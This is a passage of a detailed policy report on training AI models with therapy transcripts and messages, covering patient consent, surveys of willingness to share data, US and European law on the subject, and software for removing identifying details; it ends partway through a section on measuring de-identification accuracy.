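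Giving therapists control has some merit. A therapist may know that one client has an abusive ex-husband who would recognize the story, and can exclude that client or a single session. But the therapist's judgment about risk doesn't count as the client's permission to the company.

Upheal, a competitor of SimplePractice, says that it trains its models on a session only if the therapist has opted in and the client has explicitly agreed. In its marketing, Upheal also accuses SimplePractice of using transcripts for AI training by default, which SimplePractice denies. If Upheal does what it says, asking both therapist and client is commercially feasible.

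Therapists can't tell patients how their records will be used if they don't know themselves. Jacobin's *Your Therapist’s Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* reports that some note-taking companies' contracts include terms, which therapists may not notice, that let the companies sell therapy records and use them to train other AI. Therapists at Kaiser, which says it doesn't use the data for training, told American Community Media, whose article The Markup published, that the consent process didn't explain where recordings went or who could access them. When the therapists asked, managers told them little more than that the system complied with the rules.

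### Whether patients were free to refuse

A physician in Lawrence and colleagues' study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* reports a small survey of general patients. Of 54 respondents, 19 said they would be more likely to agree to AI recording if their clinician recommended it, 6 said they would be less likely, and the rest said it made no difference.

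The pressure is probably greater in therapy. A patient may see the same therapist every week for a year and depend on that therapist's goodwill. Some patients are in therapy because they can't refuse requests or are terrified of disappointing people. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser therapist, told American Community Media that patients often hear that the recording tool reduces burnout and gives clinicians more time with their families, which makes patients feel guilty about declining. Ligia Pacheco, another Kaiser therapist, refused the tool at her own medical appointment. The doctor stopped recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors.

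Therapists may also be under pressure. Marcucci-Morris says that managers recommend the tool to staff who have fallen behind on their notes and could face discipline. Moving the request to a receptionist or an app would make it easier for patients to refuse, though neither could answer questions as well as a therapist who understood the system.

Money can also make refusal harder. Someone who pays for their own therapy can leave a platform if they dislike its terms, but a person who gets Talkspace through an employer, as the nurse practitioner Jennifer Kamrass did, may have to give up free care and start again with a stranger. Talkspace advises people who dislike its data practices not to use the service. Their agreement still has some value, because people reasonably accept many terms they would rather not have. But it shows only that they preferred accepting the terms to losing the therapy,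 not that they were willing to have their messages used. Asking patients about that use separately, with no effect on their care, would provide much better evidence.

Most adults with depression or anxiety can decide how their data is used, but a service may ask them to decide when distress makes them less likely to read the terms. Someone who signs up at two in the morning after a panic attack has good reason to press whichever button gets them to a therapist.

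Crisis Text Line is an extreme example. This US charity's volunteer counsellors text with people in crisis, including people considering suicide. The charity shared anonymized conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded, which made software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. People who texted the charity received a link to its terms. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line defended it, but within days it stopped sharing the data and said that Loris would delete it.

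Crisis Text Line doesn't provide therapy, and improving customer service is further from helping people in distress than building a mental health chatbot is. But the charity defended itself as Talkspace did, by saying that the data was anonymized and that users had accepted the terms. This didn't satisfy the public, whose objections didn't depend on Loris having exposed anybody.

When patients are teenagers, a parent may also have to consent. Cohen told TD Cowen that 500,000 US teenagers have free access to Talkspace through government contracts. New York City's programme starts at age 13, and North Carolina's serves young people involved with the juvenile justice system, who may find it especially hard to refuse an official's offer. In a letter about the New York programme, the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy (2024) argued that federal law barred schools and their vendors from asking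 pupils many of the programme's questions unless parents could consent or opt out, and that the programme let parents do neither.

Some teenagers need help with something they can't tell their parents. That is a reason to let them get therapy without a parent's signature, but it doesn't justify letting a company use what they say. Cohen said that Talkspace wouldn't offer its chatbot to anyone under 18 because teenagers weren't ready for it. In the same interview, he said the company had trained the model on its database, but didn't say whether that included teenagers' messages. Talkspace would have trouble arguing that teenagers it considers too young to use the chatbot were old enough to agree to have their messages used to train it. New York's contract now prohibits any use of data beyond providing the service.

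### People whom patients talk about

A therapy transcript also contains information about people other than the patient, who haven't consented. Patients talk about a husband's affair, a mother's drinking, or a colleague's miscarriage. Therapists don't ask these people for permission, and they shouldn't have to, since nobody could get treatment for a bad marriage without discussing the spouse. That need justifies sharing the information in treatment, but it doesn't give a company permission to train a model on it.

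Asking the other people a patient mentions for consent isn't realistic. A message to a patient's husband, for example, would reveal that his wife was in therapy and had talked about him, which is a worse breach of confidence than the one it was meant to prevent. The patient can't consent on his behalf either. A company can only remove or change the details about other people as carefully as it does those about the patient. Deleting names isn't enough, because anyone who works out who the patient is can also identify "my husband" in the transcript.

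Consent is even harder to settle in couples therapy, because both partners are patients and one may agree to training while the other refuses. Deleting the refusing partner's lines does little to protect their privacy, since the other partner and the therapist spend much of the session responding to what they said. The sensible rule is to use the session only if both partners agree.

### What patients say when researchers ask them

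Even if patients never gave meaningful consent, it matters whether they would have. No published survey seems to have asked therapy patients whether they would let a company train an AI model on their transcripts. The closest large surveys asked people in the UK about sharing health records for research.

Kirkham, Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing*, surveyed 2,187 users of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). About 90% said they would share their mental health data for research, and 93% their physical health data. A follow-up question, "How likely would you be to share mental/physical health data for research ...", named no recipient, and people may well have pictured a university or a hospital. Many had found the survey through social media, posters or research networks, so supporters of research were probably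 overrepresented.

Jones, Nelder and colleagues (2022), in *Public opinion on sharing data from health services*, did name the recipients. They asked 29,275 UK residents how likely they would be to share de-identified data for research without being asked each time. The survey distinguished structured data, such as diagnosis codes, from records that included free text, such as clinicians' typed notes. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely". "Other companies" means companies not researching treatments.

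| Type of data | To the NHS | To other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health, structured | 89.2% | 20.6% |
| Physical health, with free text | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Mental health, structured | 85.2% | 17.6% |
| Mental health, with free text | 78.7% | 14.9% |

Willingness to share data depended far more on who would receive it than on how sensitive it was. Willingness to share with the NHS was about 10 percentage points lower for the most sensitive data than for the least sensitive, but replacing the NHS with a company lowered willingness by more than 60 points. For profit-making companies that research treatments, support and opposition were about equal. Talkspace could argue that it belongs in this group, although Cohen says its chatbot isn't therapy.

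Neither survey asked about AI, and a clinician's notes reveal less than a verbatim transcript. For both reasons, the results probably overstate patients' support for training. In Lawrence and colleagues' survey, 59% didn't want the company that supplied the recording tool to receive their data, and 35% said they would censor themselves about mental health if a tool was recording. The college-aged counselling clients interviewed for *I Don't Trust AI* were open to AI for tasks such as scheduling, but expected counsellors to tell them about it and ask for consent.

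Jones and colleagues found that most people would share mental health records with a public health service, but only about one in seven would share them with a company that wasn't researching treatments. A company therefore can't cite public support for medical research as evidence that its own patients would have agreed.

### Broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Under broad consent, a patient agrees once to a general category of future uses, and a committee usually decides whether each new project fits. For example, a patient might agree at the first appointment to let transcripts be used for "research that improves mental health care", and the committee would later decide whether a commercial chatbot qualified. This approach costs little and doesn't require finding former patients again. Talkspace's clause is similar, but it doesn't limit future uses to a category or have a committee review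 them.

Broad consent suits blood samples better than therapy records, because the donor knows what they are handing over. A patient who consents at a first appointment doesn't know that in session 20 they will talk for the first time about being abused as a child. Asking for consent again at the end of treatment would partly solve this. By then the patient knows what the transcripts contain and no longer depends on the therapist in the same way.

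Tiered consent lets patients agree to some uses of their records and refuse others. A patient might let software draft the therapist's notes and let university researchers study the transcript, but not let the company train a product on it. Jones and colleagues suggest keeping the options simple and focusing on who receives the data and whether the data include free text, since those choices mattered most to people. Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to recording in some contexts and not others, such as routine visits but not mental health assessments. In therapy, the equivalent would be to exclude particular sessions. SimplePractice has already built switches for individual clients and sessions. Giving clients control of these switches would be a large change in who decides, but would require only a fairly small change to the software.

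Under dynamic consent, a patient has an account, hears about each proposed use of their records, and can change their answer later. The company might ask in 2026 to use a transcript for a note-taking tool, and ask again in 2028 to use it for a chatbot. In the small survey about AI recording, 24 of 54 people wanted to be asked every time a clinician used AI, and only six wanted to decide once for all future visits. But people may tire of these requests and start approving them without reading. A partner who shares the patient's phone could also see a message about old therapy records.

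Dynamic consent conflicts with one way of protecting privacy, too. To act on a changed answer, someone has to know which transcript belongs to which patient. SimplePractice deliberately destroys that link, and says that it therefore can't find or delete a particular transcript later. A separate organisation could hold the key, but then the key could be stolen or a court could demand it. (Whether a company can remove a transcript's influence from a model it has already trained is another matter.)

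Patients can also help set the rules for using their data. MindKind, a project to build a mental health databank with young people in India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, randomly assigned participants to one of four systems for governing their data. As *An Application of Evidence‐Based Approaches to Engage Young People* describes, one group chose its preferred rules before consenting, while the others could only accept or decline the rules they were assigned. The comparison is useful because a person who refuses one set of rules might agree to another.

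A short tiered form seems the best of these options for commercial training on transcripts. The company would ask for consent separately from treatment, ideally at the end of therapy, and ask again if it wanted to use the transcripts for something substantially different.

### Does requiring consent skew the data?

Researchers often object that people who agree to share their records differ from those who refuse, which biases the data. The error in an average equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose 45% of patients refuse, about the share who refused after the full explanation in Lawrence and colleagues' survey. If 20% of those who agree have suicidal thoughts and 30% of those who refuse do, the true rate is 24.5%. A study of only those who agreed would report 20%, an error of 4.5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge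 this trade-off between avoiding bias and letting people control their data.

Survey evidence suggests that people with the most stigmatized conditions are not the most likely to refuse to share their data. After adjusting for satisfaction with the NHS, Kirkham and colleagues found that people who had experienced mental illness were more willing than others to share mental health data. The odds of a higher willingness rating were 2.8 times as high for people whose main condition was a personality disorder as for people with no mental illness, and 2.55 times as high for people with bipolar disorder. But each of those groups had only 23 members, and only nine people had schizophrenia or psychosis as their main condition, so the survey provides almost no evidence about people with those two conditions. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, a survey about research use of health data, young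 people with a history of self-harm had views broadly similar to those of their peers.

Ethnicity and poverty may be a bigger source of bias. Jones and colleagues found that people from ethnic minorities and the most deprived areas were less willing to share. A chatbot trained only on volunteers' sessions might therefore work less well for those groups. The company could partly correct for this by recruiting more people from those groups, paying participants, or giving their sessions more weight in training. But ignoring refusals would mean taking data without permission from the people who were most reluctant to share it.

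The bias matters most for research that measures how common something is or which treatment works. A company that trains a chatbot isn't estimating an average, and Talkspace already selects transcripts by grading them. Its archive contains only people who chose to use Talkspace and could get access to it, so it isn't a random sample of people in distress anyway. The objection is stronger for a program that detects suicide risk, because the cases are rare and every refusal could remove some of them. An opt-out that patients actually hear about may be a reasonable compromise there, especially if the program serves the same patients.

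Researchers can also lose data by not asking for consent. In the early 2010s, NHS England tried to share health records unless patients opted out, but the scheme, called care.data, failed amid public anger. Patients who distrust a recording can leave things out, which biases the transcript in a way no one can measure afterwards.

Jones and colleagues recommend letting public and academic researchers use de-identified records unless patients opt out, and giving companies no direct access to individual patients' records without consent. This answers most of the objection about useful research, because studies that need a complete population are mostly public. A company training a product would have to ask patients for consent, and Talkspace, at least, seems to need only a small part of its archive.

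## What the law requires

A company can lawfully train a model on therapy records even if no patient gave meaningful consent. US law mostly regulates records that identify a patient, so a company that removes the identifying details usually needs no further permission. European law makes it harder to treat a record as anonymous and can apply to the trained model as well as the records.

### Whom HIPAA covers

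HIPAA protects health information only when certain organisations handle it. It covers health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, and providers who send insurance claims or similar transactions electronically. It also covers "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. HIPAA applies to Talkspace because it provides care and bills insurers, and to SimplePractice because it stores records for therapists who bill insurers. HIPAA may not cover a therapist who takes only cash or a self-help app with no provider involved.

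HIPAA lets a provider use identifiable records without the patient's authorization for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of its own care. Retraining a program that looks for suicide risk among the provider's own patients fits that description fairly well, but building a chatbot to sell to the public doesn't. If the provider calls the project research, it needs either each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board. It also needs authorization to sell identifiable records.

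HIPAA's privacy rule stops applying to a record once someone has de-identified it by one of two approved methods: removing a fixed list of identifiers or having an expert judge the risk of re-identification. The rule treats de-identification as one of the provider's ordinary operations, so the provider can do it without asking or telling the patient. HIPAA then doesn't stop the company from training a model on the records, selling them or publishing them.

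A business associate, such as SimplePractice, can de-identify a provider's records for its own purposes only if its contract with the provider allows it. HIPAA therefore requires SimplePractice to get permission from therapists but not from their clients. This helps explain why the company gave therapists the setting that controls whether transcripts are kept.

HIPAA has no separate test for a model trained on de-identified records. A company complies if it removes the listed identifiers and doesn't actually know that the remaining text identifies anyone, even if the model later repeats a story that the patient's sister would recognize. The usual justification for exempting de-identified data is that nobody needs protection from a record that can't be traced to them, which is reasonable if the de-identification method works.

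### Why a transcript may get less protection than a therapist's notes

HIPAA requires the patient's authorization for almost any use of psychotherapy notes, the private notes that a therapist keeps apart from the medical record. The provider can't combine this authorization with permission for other records or, in general, refuse treatment to someone who won't sign. One exception lets a provider use the notes in its own training programmes for students and practitioners learning counselling under supervision, but it probably doesn't cover training a language model.

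De-identification isn't among the exceptions. Read literally, the rule requires the patient's authorization even for using psychotherapy notes to make a de-identified copy. If a session transcript counted as a psychotherapy note, a provider would need the patient's authorization before de-identifying it for training.

A session transcript arguably counts as psychotherapy notes under HIPAA. The definition covers notes "recorded (in any medium)" that document the contents of a counselling conversation, and a transcript does this more completely than any notes could. The argument is strongest when the therapist stores transcripts separately from the medical record and uses them only to reflect on the session.

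Most transcripts, however, don't fit HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes well. The definition covers notes that a mental health professional recorded, but software produces a transcript, and about half of the words are the patient's. HHS says psychotherapy notes get special treatment partly because they are the therapist's personal notes and are of little use to anyone else. But an AI note-taking tool uses the transcript to write the progress note, which goes into the medical record, and in text-based therapy the messages are the treatment itself. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their medical records but not psychotherapy notes. Talkspace let Jennifer Kamrass retrieve her messages, which suggests that the company doesn't treat messages as psychotherapy notes.

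HIPAA gives its strongest protection to a therapist's private note that a patient "seems ashamed about the affair", but probably gives only ordinary protection to the patient's own 2,000-word account of the affair. The rule dates from 2000, when therapists rarely had word-for-word records of sessions.

### The Federal Trade Commission and BetterHelp

When an app falls outside HIPAA, its main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's best-known case about therapy data was against BetterHelp, an online counselling company. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had promised to keep users' health information private but had given their e-mail addresses, IP addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

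BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, mostly for refunds to customers, without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC's order banned the company from sharing health data for advertising and required it to get users' express consent before disclosing their health information to other companies for most other purposes. The company also had to limit how long it keeps personal data.

The case was about advertising, and the order doesn't prohibit BetterHelp from training a model on its own records. But the case still matters for training because the FTC treated BetterHelp's hashed e-mail addresses as identifying people. Hashing converts each address into a string of characters that looks random, but Facebook could hash its own users' addresses in the same way and look for matches. A company that replaces names with codes therefore can't assume that the FTC will regard the records as anonymous.

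The FTC also holds companies to their privacy promises. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to permit new uses of data they already held could be unfair or deceptive. This is a problem for any platform that promised in 2015 to use messages only for treatment and changed its policy ten years later. Complying with HIPAA is not a complete defence, because the FTC can also bring deception cases against companies that HIPAA covers.

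FTC enforcement has large gaps. The agency brings few cases, it has no authority over most charities, and patients can't sue under the FTC Act. It is also much harder to accuse a company of deception if it made no promise or if its original terms clearly allowed training. But the agency has sometimes ordered companies to delete models built from improperly obtained data, and the risk of losing a model gives companies a stronger reason to comply than the risk of paying refunds.

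### Illinois and Colorado regulate the recording

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. National Law Review's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* (2025) describes its limits on AI in therapy, though Nevada's law on the subject had taken effect a month earlier. Illinois therapists need a client's written consent before they record or transcribe a session and use AI for tasks such as keeping records. They must tell the client that they will use AI and for what specific purpose, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

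Colorado's governor signed a similar law, HB26-1195, on June 3, 2026, and it took effect on August 12. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), a therapist who plans to record or transcribe a session with an AI system must tell the client in advance, explain the purposes, and get written, informed consent.

Neither law expressly covers training a model on the transcript afterwards. A form that says "I agree to AI transcription so that my therapist can write notes" appears to meet the recording requirement in both states, whatever the software company later does with the text. If the company already planned to train on the transcript, a client could argue that the therapist left out one of the purposes. But in both states the duty to explain falls on the therapist, who may not know the company's plans.

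Illinois's 2025 act keeps therapy records under the state's older mental health confidentiality law, which generally requires written consent naming the recipient and the purpose before a therapist discloses a record. A therapist who gave a company identifiable transcripts for its own product development without that consent could violate the older law. The 2025 act doesn't settle whether consent is still required if someone removes the identifying details first.

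Colorado's act also makes it a deceptive trade practice to falsely suggest that an AI system keeps users' data confidential much as a therapist would. This could affect a company that sells a chatbot as a private place to talk, although the act exempts some self-help tools that clearly state they are no substitute for clinical care. The rule protects people who use the chatbot, but not the earlier patients whose messages the company used to build it. The act also allows developers to build AI systems purely for research under a review board's oversight, provided nobody offers the systems to consumers.

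Most other new state laws restrict what a chatbot may do or claim to be. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tennessee, for example, bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, but a law like this doesn't restrict whose words they can train it on.

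### California's attempt at a ban

California came closest to banning training on therapy records. As amended on April 7, 2026, Senator Steve Padilla's SB 903 would have prohibited companies from sharing, selling or storing psychotherapy data, or training their AI models on it, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board's summary lists no exception for patients who consented or for de-identified data. Therapists' associations and the National Union of Healthcare Workers supported the bill.

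This version would have settled whether training was allowed, but it was badly drafted. If "storing" applied to the data, a company couldn't have hosted a therapist's records or kept messages from text-based therapy. If it applied only to models, it is unclear what it prohibited. The ban would also have stopped a patient from donating transcripts to a university project, and might have prevented Talkspace from retraining its suicide-risk program.

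Opponents of SB 903 included the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Medical Association, the technology trade group TechNet and the telehealth company Teladoc. In a letter to an Assembly committee, the California Hospital Association and its allies asked that the bill explicitly allow research and development of mental health AI. The legislature changed the ban itself, but the bill's sponsors didn't add a research exemption for training data. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) suggest that the ban changed in the June 8 amendments.

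The final text, given in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), says that a company shall not share, sell, store or train its models on psychotherapy data "in a manner inconsistent with any applicable law". Those last words removed nearly all of the ban's effect, because it then prohibited only what other laws already prohibited. The provision could still have helped with enforcement, because licensing boards could have sought court orders against violations.

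The legislature also weakened the bill's definition of consent. Under the April version, accepting broad terms didn't count as consent if they described AI "along with other unrelated information". The final version excluded such terms only if the other information was unrelated "to the privacy of medical information". A company could have argued that accepting its privacy notice counted as consent because everything in the notice concerned medical privacy, although the patient would still have had to agree by a clear, affirmative act. This consent requirement applied to AI recording, transcription and screening, not to training.

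Even the weakened bill didn't become law. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on September 30, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but overrides are rare, according to GovBuddy.

California's existing privacy law is stricter than HIPAA in one important respect. Companies that offer consumers health software, including mobile apps, can't use medical information for any purpose that isn't necessary to provide care unless they have the patient's express authorization or some other legal permission, according to a Medical Board of California (2026) briefing. Training a commercial chatbot would seem to be such a purpose. But the rule doesn't cover properly de-identified messages, because the state's medical confidentiality law defines medical information as individually identifiable.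 A separate California law prohibits re-identifying de-identified patient records, with some exceptions, and requires contracts for their sale to include the same prohibition.

Regulators would struggle to enforce any rule on training if they relied on patients' complaints. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences reported only a few complaints about AI in therapy over the previous year. In one, a therapist used AI to write notes after the person complaining had opted out. In another, a therapist accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool. Patients or therapists can notice such mistakes, but a patient has almost no way to discover that a company trained a model on old messages.

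### European rules on health records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any organisation, including an American platform, that handles the personal data of people in the EU while offering them services. Health data are a "special category" that organisations can't use unless an exception applies. One exception covers providing health care, and another covers scientific research under a law that sets suitable safeguards. For a commercial training project, the most obvious exception is the patient's explicit consent, which has to be specific, separate from other terms and as easy to withdraw as to give. Talkspace's clause allowing the use of de-identified information "for any purpose" would clearly fail this test.

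The GDPR also protects the health data of other people a patient mentions, and the patient's explicit consent doesn't cover that data. The company would have to remove or change passages about these people until nobody could identify them, or rely on another exception, such as research.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but it has no fixed list of identifiers to remove. Data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Courts and regulators have disagreed about whose means count. For example, if a clinic gives a developer transcripts labelled with code numbers and keeps the list matching those numbers to names, the clinic can easily identify the patients but the developer may not be able to.

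The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

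The Court held that coded data aren't automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way to identify the writers. But they remained personal data for the SRB, which should have told the writers about possible recipients when it collected the comments. The Court also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it.

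The decision could help a developer that receives coded transcripts from a clinic, since the developer may be able to show that it can't identify anyone. This is harder to show with therapy transcripts than with bank comments, because a patient's story can reveal who they are even without a list of names. The ruling helps the clinic less, because the clinic still has to tell patients about the possible recipients of their transcripts and needs a legal basis for sharing them.

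### When the model itself contains personal data

The GDPR can also apply to a trained model, according to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous, even though it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, and an insignificant likelihood that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Both tests take account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

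The Board gave no percentage for "insignificant". It expects regulators to decide case by case, looking at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, how it trained the model, and how well the model resists attacks such as extraction and membership inference. A company that, like SonderMind, says its checks found no memorization but doesn't describe them would need to show its tests.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the Board thinks the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later use. This gives developers a reason to prevent memorization, but a company could also break the law during training and keep a useful product. Regulators could still punish the original violation. If the model isn't anonymous, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too. The opinion doesn't analyze the special rules on health data, so a developer of a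 therapy model can't rely on its more permissive discussion of companies' "legitimate interests".

The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would specify in the regulation that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. Another would let AI developers keep some special-category data that remained in a training set despite efforts to exclude it. This would do little for the developer of a therapy model, who collects health data on purpose. In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject the new definition of personal data. The changes will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them.

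The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, covers secondary use of health data, meaning use for something other than the patient's own care. Most of its rules on secondary use start to apply in March 2029. Hospitals and other holders of electronic health data will then have to make this data available to applicants who get a permit from a public body. Companies can apply, and the permitted purposes include training AI systems as part of health research that aims to benefit patients or professionals. Patients won't have to consent, but they will be able to opt out without giving a reason.

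Permit holders will work on the data inside a secure system and can take out only results that contain no personal data. A developer that wants to take out a trained model will therefore face much the same question as in Opinion 28/2024, which is whether anyone could get patients' details from the model. The smallest businesses are exempt from supplying data unless their country decides otherwise, so many therapists in private practice won't have to supply theirs.

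### One platform under each set of rules

Suppose a US platform has ten years of messages between patients and therapists. It bills insurers, so HIPAA applies. The platform removes the identifiers HIPAA lists, trains a chatbot on the remaining text and sells the public subscriptions to the chatbot. It keeps the original messages because many of the patients are still in treatment. The patients live in Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles and Dublin, and have agreed only to the platform's general terms.

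HIPAA allows a therapy platform to train a model on messages between patients and therapists, provided it follows the de-identification rules. A patient could argue that the messages are psychotherapy notes, but would probably lose, since patient and therapist wrote them to each other as part of treatment. The FTC would focus more on what the platform promised when the patients wrote the messages. If its terms always allowed product development, the agency would have little to object to. If the platform promised to use messages only for treatment, the FTC could take action against it even though it complied with HIPAA.

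The recording rules in Illinois and Colorado wouldn't help the patients in Chicago and Denver. Those patients typed their messages, so no AI system recorded or transcribed a session. If they had spoken to their therapists by video with an AI note-taker running, the therapists would have needed their written consent to the transcription, but not necessarily to the training.

The patient in Los Angeles could object if the de-identification had failed, because the messages would still be medical information and the platform would have used them for something other than care without express authorization. If the de-identification had succeeded, California's medical confidentiality law wouldn't stop the training. The April version of SB 903 would have stopped it, but the version the governor vetoed would not have.

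The patient in Dublin has the strongest legal position. Because the platform kept the original messages, an employee could search them for a sentence from the de-identified copy and find out who wrote it. The copy is therefore probably still personal data when the platform holds it. Accepting general terms isn't explicit consent to training, so unless another exception applies, such as the one for research, the platform has to get the Dublin patient's explicit consent or leave those messages out. It can train on the same words from a patient in Chicago without asking.

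## Removing identifying details from therapy transcripts

HIPAA allows a record to be de-identified either by removing a fixed list of identifiers (Safe Harbor) or by relying on a specialist's judgment of the re-identification risk (expert determination).

### Safe Harbor

The list in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* has 18 entries. They cover details about the patient and about the patient's relatives, employers and household members:

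- Names.
- Places smaller than a state, including cities and ZIP codes. The first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if they cover more than 20,000 people.
- Every part of a date except the year, if the date relates directly to a person, and any age over 89.
- Phone numbers, fax numbers, e-mail addresses, web addresses and IP addresses.
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers, and the identifying numbers of vehicles and devices.
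- Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints, and full-face photographs.
- Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

Many items on this list rarely come up in therapy. For *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write several kinds of conversation, corrected them by hand, and marked details that could help identify someone. In the 20 one-to-one therapy sessions, they marked no phone numbers, e-mail addresses or identification numbers. About a fifth of the details they marked were occupations or relationships, such as a cousin or a boss, and Safe Harbor lists neither category. The sessions are artificial, so these proportions are only a rough guide.

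The last entry on the Safe Harbor list is open-ended, and HHS says it would cover an occupation such as "current President of State University". A company also fails Safe Harbor if it actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. In one of HHS's examples, a patient has given birth to an unusually large number of babies at once and the company knows that the press reported it. But HHS counts only clear and direct knowledge, so being aware of studies about re-identification isn't enough. A company that runs its transcripts through software and never reads the results will seldom have such knowledge, so this condition does little to protect patients in a large archive.

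Safe Harbor also lets the company keep the therapist's name, which can narrow the possible patients to that therapist's caseload. HHS warns that a narrative about a patient's history or lifestyle may contain enough context to easily identify the patient.

### Expert determination

The expert needs experience with accepted statistical methods for hiding identities, but no particular degree or certificate. The expert considers who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get, and has to document why the risk of identifying someone is very small. HHS doesn't say what number counts as very small. According to HHS, the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half. Some experts put a time limit on their approval,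 because technology and the available information change.

If the risk is too high, the expert can delete a detail, make it vaguer (34 becomes "30 to 39") or alter it slightly (34 becomes 36). One possible target is k-anonymity, meaning each record shares its identifying features with at least k − 1 others. The expert can count the matches in a table with columns for age, sex and ZIP code, but a transcript has no columns, and almost any sentence in it might let a reader recognize the patient. No other patient will match a few thousand words about one person's life, so the expert has to rely much more on judgment.

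Expert determination suits therapy transcripts better than Safe Harbor because the expert has to consider everything in the record, including the patient's job and family. HHS says both methods, even when properly applied, leave some risk that patients could be identified.

### How the software works

Researchers can remove identifiers from a small collection by hand, as Ong and colleagues did for 77 sessions. Companies need software for a collection of 140 million messages, which is too large to process by hand.

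Rules catch identifiers that have a fixed format. A US Social Security number has three digits, then two, then four, so a short search pattern finds it. *LLMs-in-the-Loop Part 2* (Gunay, Keles and Hizlan, 2024) uses rules for ten kinds of identifier, including e-mail addresses and licence plates.

Names, places and occupations have no fixed format, so the software also uses a tagger, a small language model trained on text with the identifiers marked. The tagger labels each word as the beginning of an identifier, the continuation of one, or neither. In "My sister Anna Keller moved to Dayton", it should label "Anna" as the beginning of a person's name, "Keller" as its continuation and "Dayton" as the beginning of a city's name. It uses the surrounding words to determine whether "April" refers to a daughter or the month.

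Newer tools also ask a large language model to list the identifiers. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) found that removing everything that either of two models flagged worked better than using one model, because the two made different mistakes. It also found that asking a model to verify a list of suspected identifiers made the results worse, because the model rejected a quarter of the real ones.

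A model's instructions also affect which details it removes. *AegisVox* (2026), a system for clinical speech, prompts its detection model to mark only Safe Harbor identifiers and to skip relationships and most organisations. Safe Harbor covers the names of a patient's employers, but a model that followed this prompt literally could leave them in.

The software then replaces each identifier it finds, either with a placeholder such as "[NAME]" or with an invented substitute. Substitutes help to hide the identifiers it misses. If the software misses one name out of 100 and replaces the rest with placeholders, the name left is obviously real, but a stranger can't pick it out if the other 99 are invented names. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight". It works less well on people who know the patient, since they may recognize a real name alongside the story it belongs to.

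Replacing names can also produce better training data than masking them. *Psy-Insight* (2025), which presents a set of counselling dialogues, found that masking names made its fine-tuned model worse, and used stock names instead, such as "Smith" for men and "Mary" for women. Stock names keep the sentences natural but give up much of the protection that substitutes can offer, because a real name the software missed, such as "Kowalczyk", would stand out among the Smiths. The software should draw on a wide range of names and give each person the same one throughout, so that the patient's sister, for example, doesn't appear to be several people.

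Speech adds difficulties. People interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, and transcription software may write "Siobhan" as "Shavon", which a tagger may not recognize as a name, though a friend reading the transcript would. Roller and colleagues converted their dialogues to artificial speech in 11 languages and transcribed it. Their software couldn't confidently match about 7% of the details they had marked to words in the new transcript, so people had to check those.

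### How much the software misses

Recall is the share of real identifiers that the software finds. Precision is the share of what it removes that really was identifying:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed)

precision = correctly removed ÷ everything removed

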